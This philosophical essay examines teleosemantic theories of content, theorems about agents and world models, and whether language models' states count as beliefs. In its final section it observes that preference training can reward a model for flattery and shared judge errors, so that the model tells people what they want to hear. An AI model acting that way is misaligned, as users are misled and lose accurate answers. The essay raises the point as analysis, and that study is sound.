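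If the animal only drinks, the interface is right every time and the realist system is right half the time. If it drinks, wades and swims equally often, the interface is right two-thirds of the time ((1 + ½ + ½)/3) and the realist system five-sixths of the time ((½ + 1 + 1)/3). A system with four signals, one for each depth, would always be right. So varied needs make it useful to distinguish more of the world, but they favour keeping the order of the depths only if the needs depend on that order, as wading and swimming do.

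Prakash and colleagues say the opposite about change, claiming that payoffs that vary over time increase the pressure against accurate perception. Part of the disagreement comes from what each side assumes the animal knows. Prakash and colleagues assume it knows its current payoff function, so the Fitness-only strategy can work out new averages whenever the animal's needs change, but only if it has kept the probabilities of the different states of the world. Angelucci and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, also argue against Hoffman that acquiring information with no present use helps in a changing environment, though only up to a point. They claim this holds even when the two perceptual systems they compare use the same number of bits.

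On a teleosemantic account of content, none of these models shows that an interface produces false perceptions. The signal for pools of depth 2 and 3 leads the animal to drink, and drinking succeeds at those depths. On Millikan's rule the signal means something like *good drinking here*, which is true. Hoffman's group calls the system non-veridical because it doesn't preserve the structure of the world, but a signal can leave out structure without being wrong.

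### Whether accuracy becomes trivial

If a teleosemanticist can always give a useful state a content that makes it true, the claim that accuracy is useful is trivial. This worry is strongest when someone takes the prey's alarm to mean *a predator is likely enough to be worth fleeing*. A rustle does make a predator that likely, so an alarm that seemed false 92% of the time becomes true almost every time. It could still be false on an island where predators had died out. But if "likely" just means likely given the rustle, the alarm is wrong only when the animal's own mechanism misfires.

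The standard teleosemantic theories don't give the alarm the content *a predator is likely enough*. Fleeing benefited the animal's ancestors only when there was a predator, not whenever one was probable. Millikan's rule therefore gives the content *predator here*, just as Papineau holds that the vervet monkeys' call means *eagle* even if most calls are false alarms. On this reading the alarm is useful even though it is usually false, so usefulness and truth remain distinct. A perfectly accurate alarm would still serve the animal better. "Likely enough" better describes what a person thinks before crossing the road, since people can think about probabilities themselves.

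Teleosemantics rules out a state that is useful, stable and *always* false, and Mendelovici and Artiga disagree about such states. On Mendelovici's definition, a representation reliably misrepresents if it stands for some property, every attribution of that property made with it is false, and these attributions reliably occur in the same kind of circumstances. She had originally required "most or all" of the attributions to be false, but Artiga pointed out that an ordinary danger signal with many false alarms might then qualify. An alarm that is right 8% of the time is no problem for teleosemantics, because the occasions when it is right determine what it means.

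Mendelovici objects that teleosemantics ties truth to another kind of success, so that a representation can't be false unless something else has also gone wrong. Her example is the feeling of how heavy things are, which helps people tell them apart and recognise them again, but also tempts people to think that a rock that is hard to lift on Earth would be hard to lift on the Moon. She suggests that the feeling may represent heaviness as belonging to the rock alone, although it responds to a relation between the rock and the Earth. If so, it is always both wrong and useful. A teleosemanticist can answer that the feeling correctly represents how hard the rock is to lift here, and that the mistake lies in the conclusion about the Moon. That may be right, but Mendelovici thinks psychologists should settle the question by investigation, and that the answer shouldn't follow from a theory of content.

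Mendelovici also argues that the theory makes it too easy to prove that things exist, because if representing redness is useful, it would follow that there are red things. Artiga accepts the inference. He replies that a property can't explain why selection favoured a representation unless the property existed. Mendelovici compares this reply to a defence of a theory on which she imagines something if and only if it is true. That theory implies that whatever she imagines is true, and she thinks it can't be defended by replying that, according to the theory, this only means that whatever is true is true.

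Artiga looks for independent support in arguments about innate ideas. Philosophers deny that the concept of a carburettor is innate, he thinks because there were no carburettors when humans evolved. Mendelovici answers that they deny it because the concept would have been useless. The existence of something that fits an idea is neither necessary nor sufficient for the idea to be useful. She seems to be right about the argument those philosophers give. But Artiga could still say that nobody has explained what would make a simple perceptual state about a property that had never played any part in its use.

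So on a teleosemantic view, part of the link between accuracy and usefulness is true by definition. If a state has a single, stable use, the claim that selection would not preserve it if it were always false follows from how the view defines content, not from a discovery about nature. We can still investigate how often the state is true, how finely it distinguishes between situations, and how much a better cue would help. Good's theorem and the models of bananas and bark beetles address these questions without assuming that function fixes content.

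A state with more than one use leaves more room for error. McKay and Dennett imagine an alarm clock that secretly sets itself ten minutes fast to get its owner out of bed. Once the owner knows, he subtracts ten minutes and gains nothing. Similarly, if an animal used Peacocke's distorted distances only for running from predators, the state that was supposed to mean *20 feet* would in effect mean *30 feet*. It can still mean *20 feet* if the animal also uses it to judge jumps, which succeed only when the gap is 20 feet. The use in jumping then fixes the state's content, so the state is inaccurate but useful when applied to predators.

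When a belief is made up of several concepts, its content depends even less on whether the belief is true or helpful. Mendelovici sets aside representations that get their content from their parts, because her argument doesn't apply to them. A patient's belief that his illness will be cured gets its content from his concepts of illness and cure, which people use correctly in countless other thoughts. The belief could be false for every patient who ever held it, and help them all, and still mean the same thing.

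## Agents without beliefs and believers without goals

Demski calls accuracy a subgoal, and he defines beliefs as states that something has optimized for accuracy. Together these claims seem to go in a circle. People usually adopt a subgoal because they believe it will help, as someone who wants tea boils water because they believe tea needs boiling water. If accuracy is a subgoal in this sense, then:

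1. An agent pursues accuracy only if it already believes that accurate states will help it.
2. A state is a belief only if something has optimized it for accuracy.
3. What does this optimizing is the agent's own pursuit of accuracy.
4. So an agent needs a belief before it can get its first belief.

The third step is false of most agents. No ancestor of the prey animal had to believe that good hearing was useful. Animals that were better at hearing rustles left more offspring, who inherited the better ears. Similarly, a training procedure can change an artificial system's settings after each error without the system needing any belief about whether errors matter. Deliberately pursuing accuracy, as when someone has their eyes tested, does require beliefs, but by then selection and learning have already supplied some.

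In Gallow's terms, accuracy can therefore be valuable for an agent's goals even if the agent can't pursue it, rationally or otherwise. A thermostat counts as an agent if an agent is just a system whose behaviour is organized to bring about certain outcomes. Whatever temperature the owner chooses, the thermostat is more likely to reach it if the metal strip inside bends in step with the room's temperature. So accuracy is instrumentally convergent for the thermostat, even though the thermostat can't pursue it and hardly anyone thinks a thermostat has beliefs.

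Living things may not stay in this condition for long, since selection will often give them mechanisms with the function that Demski's definition requires.

### From correlation to accuracy

A tree grows a wide ring in a wet year, so the widths of its rings correlate with past rainfall, but nothing in the tree uses this correlation. A thermostat uses the correlation between temperature and the shape of a strip inside it, because its makers chose a strip that changes shape with temperature and connected it to the heating.

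The thermostat uses the correlation between the strip's bend and the room's temperature, but that doesn't make accuracy the strip's function. Suppose the strip bends as if the room were three degrees warmer than it is. The owner feels cold and turns the dial up three degrees, after which the room is comfortable again and the thermostat does its job perfectly. A wall thermometer that reads three degrees too high is wrong however comfortable the room is, because its makers adjusted it to match the temperature, not to bring anything about.

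A state has the function of being accurate when some process keeps or corrects it according to how well it matches the world, and not only according to whether one particular response turns out well. This distinction is easier to draw in examples than in theory, because selection for a successful response is partly selection for the match that made it succeed, and Dretske's rule would give even the thermostat's strip the function of indicating the temperature.

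William Ramsey set a different test, the "job description challenge," in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*. He argued that anyone who calls an inner state a representation must explain what it does that is recognizably the work of a representation. The firing pin in a gun moves when someone pulls the trigger, and gunsmiths put it there because it does. But it only passes the movement on, so calling it a representation of the trigger explains nothing. Ramsey thought that many of the "detectors" in psychology and neuroscience are relays of this kind. Having a biological function doesn't make a detector a representation, since its function may just be to relay a signal. He did accept inner maps and models as representations, which a system can consult in place of the thing represented.

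Someone who thinks bee dances have content will find this too strict as a test of all representation. It is more useful as a test of belief, because we expect a belief to do more than trigger a response.

### From the thermostat to the planning animal

The Watt governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. At a steady speed, the angle θ between each arm and the spindle is given by

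cos θ = g / (lΩ²),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of the arm and Ω the spindle's rate of rotation. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 38° at 5 radians per second and 57° at 6.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the angle nevertheless doesn't represent the speed. When the engine speeds up or slows down, the arms lag behind, so the formula no longer holds, and the angle and the speed continuously affect each other. Van Gelder thought that equations describing the two together explain the governor better than talk of representation. William Bechtel replied that the angle stands in for the speed, because the valve can respond to the speed only by responding to the angle.

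The lag is a weak reason to deny representation, since a report can be late. But Ramsey's test supports van Gelder's conclusion, because the arms pass on a movement much as the firing pin does. The governor seems to belong with the thermostat. An engineer adjusts the linkage until the engine runs steadily, whether or not the angle matches anything.

Learned policies are harder to classify. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. Engineers call an agent "model-free" if it learns a policy without building an explicit model of its surroundings. Suppose such an agent turns left in a maze and receives a reward of 6. One kind of model-free agent becomes more likely to turn left. Another kind stores a number for each turn and moves it towards the reward that follows. If the number for turning left was 4, it might rise to 5, and if it was 8, it might fall to 7.

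Unlike the strength of the first learner's habit, the second learner's number has a correct value, because the procedure moves it up or down according to how far it is from the reward. The number has the function of matching something, so on Demski's definition it is a good candidate for a belief about reward, though not about where the walls are. An agent that engineers call "model-free" can therefore still have beliefs in Demski's sense.

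*E. coli* swims towards food by comparing the present concentration of a nutrient with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and changing direction less often when the concentration is rising. To do this, it keeps a chemical record that slowly adjusts to the current concentration. The record can be out of date, and the bacterium has a mechanism whose function is to update it. This is closer to an accuracy function than anything in the thermostat, or in the magnetic bacteria, which just line up with a field. But the record has only one use, so Millikan would presumably call it something simpler than a belief, and Ramsey might still call it a relay that responds after a delay.

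An animal that plans is the clearest case. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without finding any food. When food appeared on the eleventh day, these rats soon made as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there from the start. They had apparently learned the layout before they had any use for it. That is hard to explain if learning only strengthens responses that bring food, though critics have suggested that exploring, or leaving the maze, was rewarding in itself. If the rats learned the layout, they had states that a mechanism had fitted to the maze and that could later guide them to food, to water or away from danger, and such states pass both Ramsey's test and Demski's.

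### The good regulator theorem

Several mathematical results are supposed to show that no agent can do well without something like a belief. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper whose title claimed that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it. If that were true, even the thermostat would contain a model.

Their set-up has a system in some state s, a regulator that chooses an action r, and an outcome z that depends on both. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measured by entropy,

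H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

They proved that among the best regulators, the simplest always does the same thing in the same state, so that r is a function of s. Suppose that in some state the best regulator sometimes takes an action leading to one outcome and sometimes an action leading to another. Always choosing one of the two would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't the best. All the actions a best regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest one takes only one of them.

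The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title. Suppose that a machine controls the blinds in a room, that half of all days are sunny, and that the room is always dark with the blinds closed. If the machine closes the blinds on sunny days and every second cloudy day, and half-opens them on the rest, the room is dark 75% of the time and dim 25%, and the entropy of its brightness is about 0.81 bits. If the machine always closes the blinds, the entropy is zero, so this is the best and simplest policy. A machine that follows it meets the conditions of the theorem, but nobody could learn anything about the weather from it.

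*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection in general form, crediting Wentworth. The "model" is just a consistent policy, which could assign the same action to every state. The theorem also assumes that the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state, as *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) points out, so it can hardly explain why a regulator would need to find anything out.

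Wentworth proposed a repair in 2021, in which the regulator first receives some data and must decide what to remember before it learns which of many tasks it will face. If the tasks are varied enough, the best compact summary it can keep is equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states given the data. This is closer to belief, and it results from the variety of tasks, as it did for the animal that judged the depth of pools.

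### Beliefs by interpretation

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) reinterpret Conant and Ashby's slogan. They prove that whenever an agent can keep things within acceptable limits, even if it doesn't observe everything, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its senses.

For example, a hypothetical thermostat has the goal of keeping a room between 19 and 25 degrees. At each step, the room warms by one degree if the heating is on and cools by one degree if it is off. A sensor then detects whether the temperature is at least 22 degrees, and the thermostat switches the heating off if it is and on if it isn't.

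The observer looks for a regulating set, which is a set of combined states of the thermostat and the room that all meet the aim and that the system never leaves if it starts in one of them. In each of the thermostat's states, the observer attributes to it the belief that the room has one of the temperatures that go with that state in the set. The proof is essentially that if this belief is true now, the next one will be true too, because the system can't leave the set.

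The thermostat has several regulating sets, including these:

| Regulating set | "Belief" when the heating is on | "Belief" when the heating is off |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 21 degrees | 22 degrees |
| Intermediate | 19 to 21 degrees | 22 to 25 degrees |
| Largest | 19 to 24 degrees | 20 to 25 degrees |

The same thermostat can be certain of the exact temperature or quite unsure of it, depending on the set the observer prefers. Virgo and colleagues accept this and hold that the observer also chooses the aim, which for an organism may be a fiction that stands in for a hypothesis about its evolutionary history. A teleosemanticist would say that the history fixes the aim, so no observer has to choose one. That removes one choice but doesn't obviously settle which row of the table is right.

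The theorem applies to everything that meets an aim, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" is always that all is well. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose states change in complicated ways with the clues, so the detective's model would be worth taking seriously. They don't yet have a way to measure how trivial a model is.

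Their result is close to one that Demski had conjectured. In the comments under the 2024 dialogue on function, he wrote that there may be a theorem that if it is useful to regard something as purposive, we can regard it as having beliefs. The doorstop example shows that "can" is too weak. It is useful to know that a doorstop is for holding doors open, and we can regard it as believing that all is well, but nobody would gain anything by doing so. Richens and colleagues have a similar complaint about older theorems such as Leonard Savage's, which derive an agent's beliefs and values from consistent choices. They object that this method may fit a world model even to a policy that acts at random. If Demski's conjecture were strengthened to claim that attributing the beliefs is also useful, the doorstop would refute it, unless the conjecture also required a richer kind of purpose.

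### Robust agents and causal models

Two later theorems concern what an agent must have learned about its actual environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that keeps choosing well when its environment changes in ways it knows about.

Suppose that a doctor must decide whether to treat patients for an infection, and that treating a healthy patient is exactly as bad as failing to treat an infected one. She should treat if more than half the patients are infected. An observer who doesn't know the infection rate p can find it out from her decisions. The observer tells her that a fraction q of patients, picked at random, have already been cured, and raises q until she stops treating. A good doctor stops when

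(1 − q)p = 0.5.

If she stops at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. The proof uses many tests like this, each of which varies the proportions in a mix of possible changes to find where the best decision switches. The tests also reveal what causes what. If the observer tells the doctor that nurses have been warming the thermometers, she should ignore high readings, because infections cause high readings and not the other way round.

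If an agent always chooses optimally, the tests recover the full causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects how good its decisions are, except in finely balanced special cases. If it falls slightly short of optimal, they recover an approximation that may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

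The assumptions are strong. The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including those it can't observe, and its decision must not affect the environment. Diagnosing a patient meets the second assumption, but walking to a water hole doesn't. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop it, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, gets the result "even under mediation".

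### General agents and world models

The 2025 theorem covers agents that do change their environment. It keeps the environment's rules fixed and varies the agent's goals. The world has finitely many states, all fully observable to the agent, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. Every state must be reachable from every other, which excludes death and other irreversible events. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the length of the longest one. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.5, the agent achieves each goal at least half as often as the best agent could.

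Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate the true probability P of any transition from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

If P is 0.7, n is 101 and δ is 0.5, the estimate is within about 0.09 of the truth. So even an agent that often fails must have a policy that closely matches the environment, if its goals are long enough. Rare events are an exception, because if P is 0.001, the error for a perfect agent at the same depth could be over four times P.

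The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a gate with an unknown probability. The agent may either raise its left arm and then try to get the gate to open at most r times in ten presses, or raise its right arm and try to get it to open more than r times. The arm it raises shows which goal it thinks is more achievable, or at least which one it acts on. If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so a perfect agent changes from the right arm to the left when r reaches seven. An observer who sees the agent change at seven can conclude that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. A hundred presses would narrow the range to between about 0.694 and 0.704.

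The theorem doesn't extend to agents whose goals all concern the next moment. To open a gate now, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to open it, not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from a policy that is optimal only for such goals. A creature that acts only by reflex could therefore be very successful without having a model that anyone could extract.

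*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result by dropping the assumptions that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. Agents that randomize must still contain a model of their environment, though the estimates are less precise and δ has to be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle only choices between two sequences.

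In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether real agents meet the main condition. They prove that if an agent responds only to the current state and is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, some goal is deep enough that the agent fails at a higher rate. Small errors compound, so an agent with 99% of the best possible chance at one step has less than 1% of the best possible chance at a goal that repeats the step 500 times. Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time, and expect agents' models to be accurate only in parts. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can certify that an agent's behaviour fits a known part of the world but can't be used to explore an unknown part.

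Failing the condition may matter less in practice than it seems. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, but their method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

### Whether a recoverable model is a belief

A locksmith can work out the heights of the pins in a lock from the cuts in its key, but the key has no beliefs about the lock. Richens and colleagues claim to have shown only that a world model is encoded in the agent's policy. They don't claim that the agent uses the model for planning, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

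The proof needs only the agent's answers to the bets, and a short list could supply them. For the lever and a hundred presses, the list would have "right arm" for every r from 0 to 69 and "left arm" from 70 to 100. An observer can infer the probability of 0.7 from this list, but the agent might contain nothing more than the list. If training strengthened each entry separately because it led to success, nothing in the agent has the function of matching the probability, and the entries are relays on Ramsey's test.

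But such lists soon become impossibly long. With only two possible sub-goals at each step, there are 1,024 ten-step sequences and 2^1,024 ways to combine them into either-or goals, a number with 309 digits. No physical agent could store a separate answer for each goal. An agent that handles a large and varied selection of them very likely reuses some compact state, and training will have adjusted that state to fit the world, since one wrong value would spoil many answers. This seems to be the best way to argue from the theorem that such an agent has beliefs, but it depends heavily on limits of storage, which are not part of the theorem.

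False belief is another difficulty. The method recovers the true probability, within some error, because it assumes the agent is competent. If the lever had been repaired yesterday, the agent might still bet on 0.7 when the true probability is now 0.9, and a teleosemanticist would want to say that it has a false belief. For such cases, Richens and colleagues offer a variant that assumes the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model. The same method then recovers that model, whether or not it is true. But because this variant assumes that the agent has a model, it can't show that agents need one.

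The older theorem raises the same question in a cruder form. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) grants that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense" but denies that this is enough for experience. There are much less controversial grounds for denying that it is enough for belief, since the thermostat's bimetallic strip has one use, produces one effect, and needs no correction when it is off by three degrees.

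### Accuracy without a goal

The converse case, which Demski calls an oddity, is a process that forms beliefs but serves no goal beyond accuracy. It is hard to see how such a process would arise, because evolution keeps mechanisms that help their owners reproduce, and people build instruments because they want to know or do something.

A process could become goal-free after its purpose had lapsed. For example, an automatic weather station might keep recalibrating its sensors every night after everyone who might read its records has left. The records would still have the function of matching the weather, on any view that bases function on how a thing came to be there. Whether they count as beliefs depends on how one resolves the doubts about maps and early vision, which apply to Demski's definition generally. Such a process is therefore odd because of its origin rather than how it works, and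 it is no longer odd if it originated in someone else's goals.

It is harder to say what lacking a goal requires. If the station sent out balloons to improve its records, its behaviour would be organized to bring about an outcome, accurate records, so it would be an agent with an unusual goal. A believer that isn't an agent must therefore be passive. Demski has also suggested that the only optimization in a purely epistemic system would be for accuracy, and that it would work only by changing the map to fit the territory.

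This restriction matters when a forecast can affect the event it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of failing if people hear that it is safe, but a forecast of failure would start a run and raise the chance to 99%. Forecasts of 1% and 99% would both be exactly right, and they would have the same expected squared error, 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either forecast, although the difference would matter a great deal to depositors. If something in the system came to favour whichever forecast made the world easier to predict, the system would be steering events and would have become an agent. A system that ignores its own influence avoids this, but its forecasts may still cause the bank to fail.

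The table uses Demski's definition of belief and does not add the requirement that the state take part in reasoning. The bacterium is the entry most open to dispute.

| | Has states with the function of being accurate | Has no such states |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent** | A rat that plans its route; a learner that corrects stored numbers towards the reward; perhaps a bacterium that tracks a nutrient | A thermostat that its owner adjusts only for comfort; the Watt governor; a learner that only strengthens habits |
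| **Not an agent** | An abandoned weather station that recalibrates itself; a passive forecaster that ignores its own influence | A tree with its rings, considered only as a record of rainfall; a doorstop |

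## Whether language models have beliefs on this account

A learner that stores a number for each turn in a maze, and corrects it towards the reward, has a state whose function is to match something. A large language model learns from text in a broadly similar way. It takes in a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. A model may have more than 100 billion of them. Processing a passage also produces temporary patterns of activity in the model, called activations. Philosophers who ask whether language models represent anything are mostly asking about activations.

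### Training as a source of function

In the first stage of training, pre-training, the model receives a piece of existing text with the next token hidden. The training procedure then compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and calculates a loss:

loss = −log₂ p(actual next token).

If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 1/4 after "The capital of Poland is", and the next word is "Warsaw", the loss is 2 bits. If the probability were 1/2, the loss would be 1 bit. Training changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

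A language model has its final weights because the changes that produced them lowered the loss during training, much as zebras have stripes because stripes kept flies off earlier zebras. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) treat training as a form of selection that gives a model's inner states their functions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models meet five conditions that theories of representation impose, including the teleosemantic requirement of a selection process like evolution.

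Unlike evolution, training usually adjusts one set of weights instead of choosing between rival sets, so it is unclear what would count as the population that Garson's definition requires. Shea's theory is easier to apply, because it allows learning from feedback to confer functions. Demski's word "optimized" is broader still. On Millikan's theory, the states might have derived functions from a training procedure that engineers designed to produce good predictors.

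The loss also rewards accuracy in an exact sense. Suppose that "Warsaw" follows a certain phrase 90% of the time, and one other word follows it otherwise. If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of p, its average loss is

−0.9 log₂ p − 0.1 log₂(1 − p).

The average loss is lowest, at 0.47 bits, when p is 0.9. It rises to 1 bit if p is 0.5 and to 0.68 bits if p is 0.99, so overconfidence raises the loss too. The model's probabilities therefore seem to have the function of matching how often words follow one another. On Demski's definition, that makes them good candidates for beliefs about text. It is much less clear that the model has any states about Poland.

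### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them stand for. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Language models process vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière call the corresponding difficulty the vector grounding problem. They ask how these vectors could refer to things in the world without relying on human interpreters.

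Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a well-known argument that language models trained only on text can't learn what words mean. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages by an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. Its answers may look sensible, but it has never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with one.

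"Grounding" can mean several things, including connecting words with sensory states or with other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the grounding problem, because it connects a representation with the thing it is about, while the other kinds connect representations with more representations. Cojocariu agrees in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (2026) that referential grounding is the relevant kind but says the problem is still unsolved.

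The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) takes two conditions from teleosemantic theories. A state must have a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The first condition is easier to meet. People who write about coconuts have usually had some contact with coconuts, or with other people who have, so their text carries information about coconuts. Most people know about enriched uranium only through a chain of other people, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

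Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out a weakness in this chain. People often talk about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This is a good objection to treating the word as a coconut detector, but it matters less for general facts, such as that coconuts grow on palms, which writers can report reliably wherever they are.

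### The next word or the world

The second condition is harder to meet, because pre-training seems to reward only the prediction of words. Patrick Butlin concluded in 2021 that models trained this way have no functions that involve the world, though he has since modified his view. Grindrod adds that a model could learn to predict text in a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions referred to nothing. Successful prediction therefore doesn't require content about the world, but a model trained on English might still have such content, because its training history would be different.

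Williams gives an example in which Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, but the news hasn't spread and most people still write that it is Warsaw. A model that produces "Warsaw" has failed if its function is to name the capital, but succeeded if its function is to predict the most likely word. Williams holds that the model's training history determines which function it has. Pre-training doesn't penalize the most likely continuation of a sentence for being false, so it can't have selected against such falsehoods.

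Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that predicting the next token is only the proximate function of a model's states, which can also have an ultimate function that involves the world. They argue that there are far more ways to describe situations than situations, so a model that keeps track of the situation needs to store much less than one that memorizes descriptions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a corpus mentions each of 200 capitals in the same 1,000 sentence patterns. Memorizing every sentence would take 200,000 entries, while storing the capitals and the patterns separately would take 1,200.

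This shows why training favours some compact state, but not what the state is about. As with the frog, there is more than one candidate: the state might stand for which city is the capital or for which city people call the capital. Artiga's method would favour the first reading, since Warsaw's being the capital explains why people write that it is, and not the other way round. Millikan's rule arguably favours the second, because the part of the model that uses the state has the function of making the right token likely, and it would have succeeded just as well if all the writers had made the same mistake about Poland.

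Training text also contains fiction, lies and popular errors. To predict the text of a novel set in an imaginary Poland, a model needs to track what is true in the novel. A state that tracks Poland's real capital may help with both factual text and fiction, since novelists often borrow from reality, but pre-training does not privilege it over a state that tracks what is true in the novel. In their post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this whole argument as the more tentative of their two, and find it most plausible in formally constrained domains such as board games.

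They also suggest that a model in use can acquire a task that involves the world. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave models a few examples that paired colour words with numerical colour codes, such as "cyan" with 0, 100, 100, and the models had to continue the pattern. The right answer depends on the colour as well as the word. But the weights don't change during this exercise, so a sceptic could say that the model is using functions it already had, if it had any.

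### Evidence from inside the models

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. They then trained a probe, a separate program, to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

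This result shows only a correlation. The activations might preserve only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from that list. Neel Nanda and colleagues therefore changed the activation pattern for a square from "yours" to "mine", and the model began to predict moves that fitted the altered board. So the model was using the pattern to choose its predictions. Since the pattern helps only when it fits the position, it is reasonable to think that training favoured it for fitting the position, which is what an accuracy function requires.

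The Othello result is hard to extend to facts about Poland. The rules of Othello and a written list of moves determine where every piece is, but no amount of text determines the capital of Poland in this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call games a special case, with fixed pieces, explicit rules and definite success.

Other evidence concerns the structure of models' activations. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce with a standard three-dimensional map of the colours, and found that words for similar colours tend to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant. Williams warns that it may be a side effect of how people use colour words. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how the colours are related, so a model that captures only the use of the words will also match the colours.

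Williams follows Shea in requiring the system to exploit such a match, and divides this into two requirements. First, the system's processing must respond to the internal structure. Slight differences in hue between the neurons in someone's brain might happen to match something outside it, but they wouldn't meet this requirement because nothing in the brain responds to them. Second, the match must help explain the system's success. Even if a frog's brain uses distances between its patterns of activity, and these happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, that match doesn't help explain how the frog catches its food.

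A study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick bears on the first requirement. They gave a model the capital of France as an example and asked it for the capital of Poland. At a certain layer, the model added a particular vector to its activations, and its most likely output changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added this vector to the activations for other countries, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". According to Williams, the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it made the right city more likely but didn't make it the output.

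The experiment suggests that the model uses a relation between its states, but it doesn't show that the relation is about geography. The same method worked more often for turning verbs into the past tense, so the model uses the same mechanism for facts about words as for facts about other things.

A more ambitious claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that large models are converging on the structure of reality. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed it in 2024 after comparing models of different types. They call two models aligned if inputs that produce similar activations in one also produce similar activations in the other, and they found that larger and better models were more aligned with each other. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) object that alignment is another kind of correlation, so it faces the disjunction problem and can't show what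 the models' states represent.

Landau and Keren also report a technical challenge to the hypothesis. Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. For example, if one in a hundred unrelated patterns matches some feature by chance, a model with 1,000 patterns will have about 10 false matches and a model with 100,000 will have about 1,000. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this effect, much of the reported alignment disappeared, leaving a more modest alignment.

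### Training on what people prefer

Pre-training isn't the end of the process for most chatbots. Developers go on to adjust the weights so that the answers are more helpful, harmless and accurate. In one method, Direct Preference Optimization, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. If they prefer answer *a* to answer *b*, training lowers

loss = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b)) ] ),

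where π₀ is the probability of an answer before this stage, π is its probability now, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The constant β controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour. At the start, π equals π₀ and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 1, the probability of *a* doubles and the probability of *b* halves, the loss falls to −ln(4/5), or about 0.22.

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their most straightforward argument on this stage. Suppose the judges always choose the answer with fewer falsehoods. Training will favour inner states that help the model produce true answers, and these states persist because they carry information about the world. Success now depends on how things are, not only on which words usually follow which. The model's occasional mistakes don't count against the argument.

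However, nothing in the formula refers to the world. Facts about Poland affect the loss only through the judge's choice between *a* and *b*. Training therefore favours any error the judges share, and it favours flattery if they like it. Goldstein and Levinstein, who think that models do represent the world, describe the initial case for scepticism in similar terms, saying that developers train models to predict text and "then to tell people what they want to hear". A model that learned only to please its judges would, like the car dealer trying to make a sale, say whatever worked.

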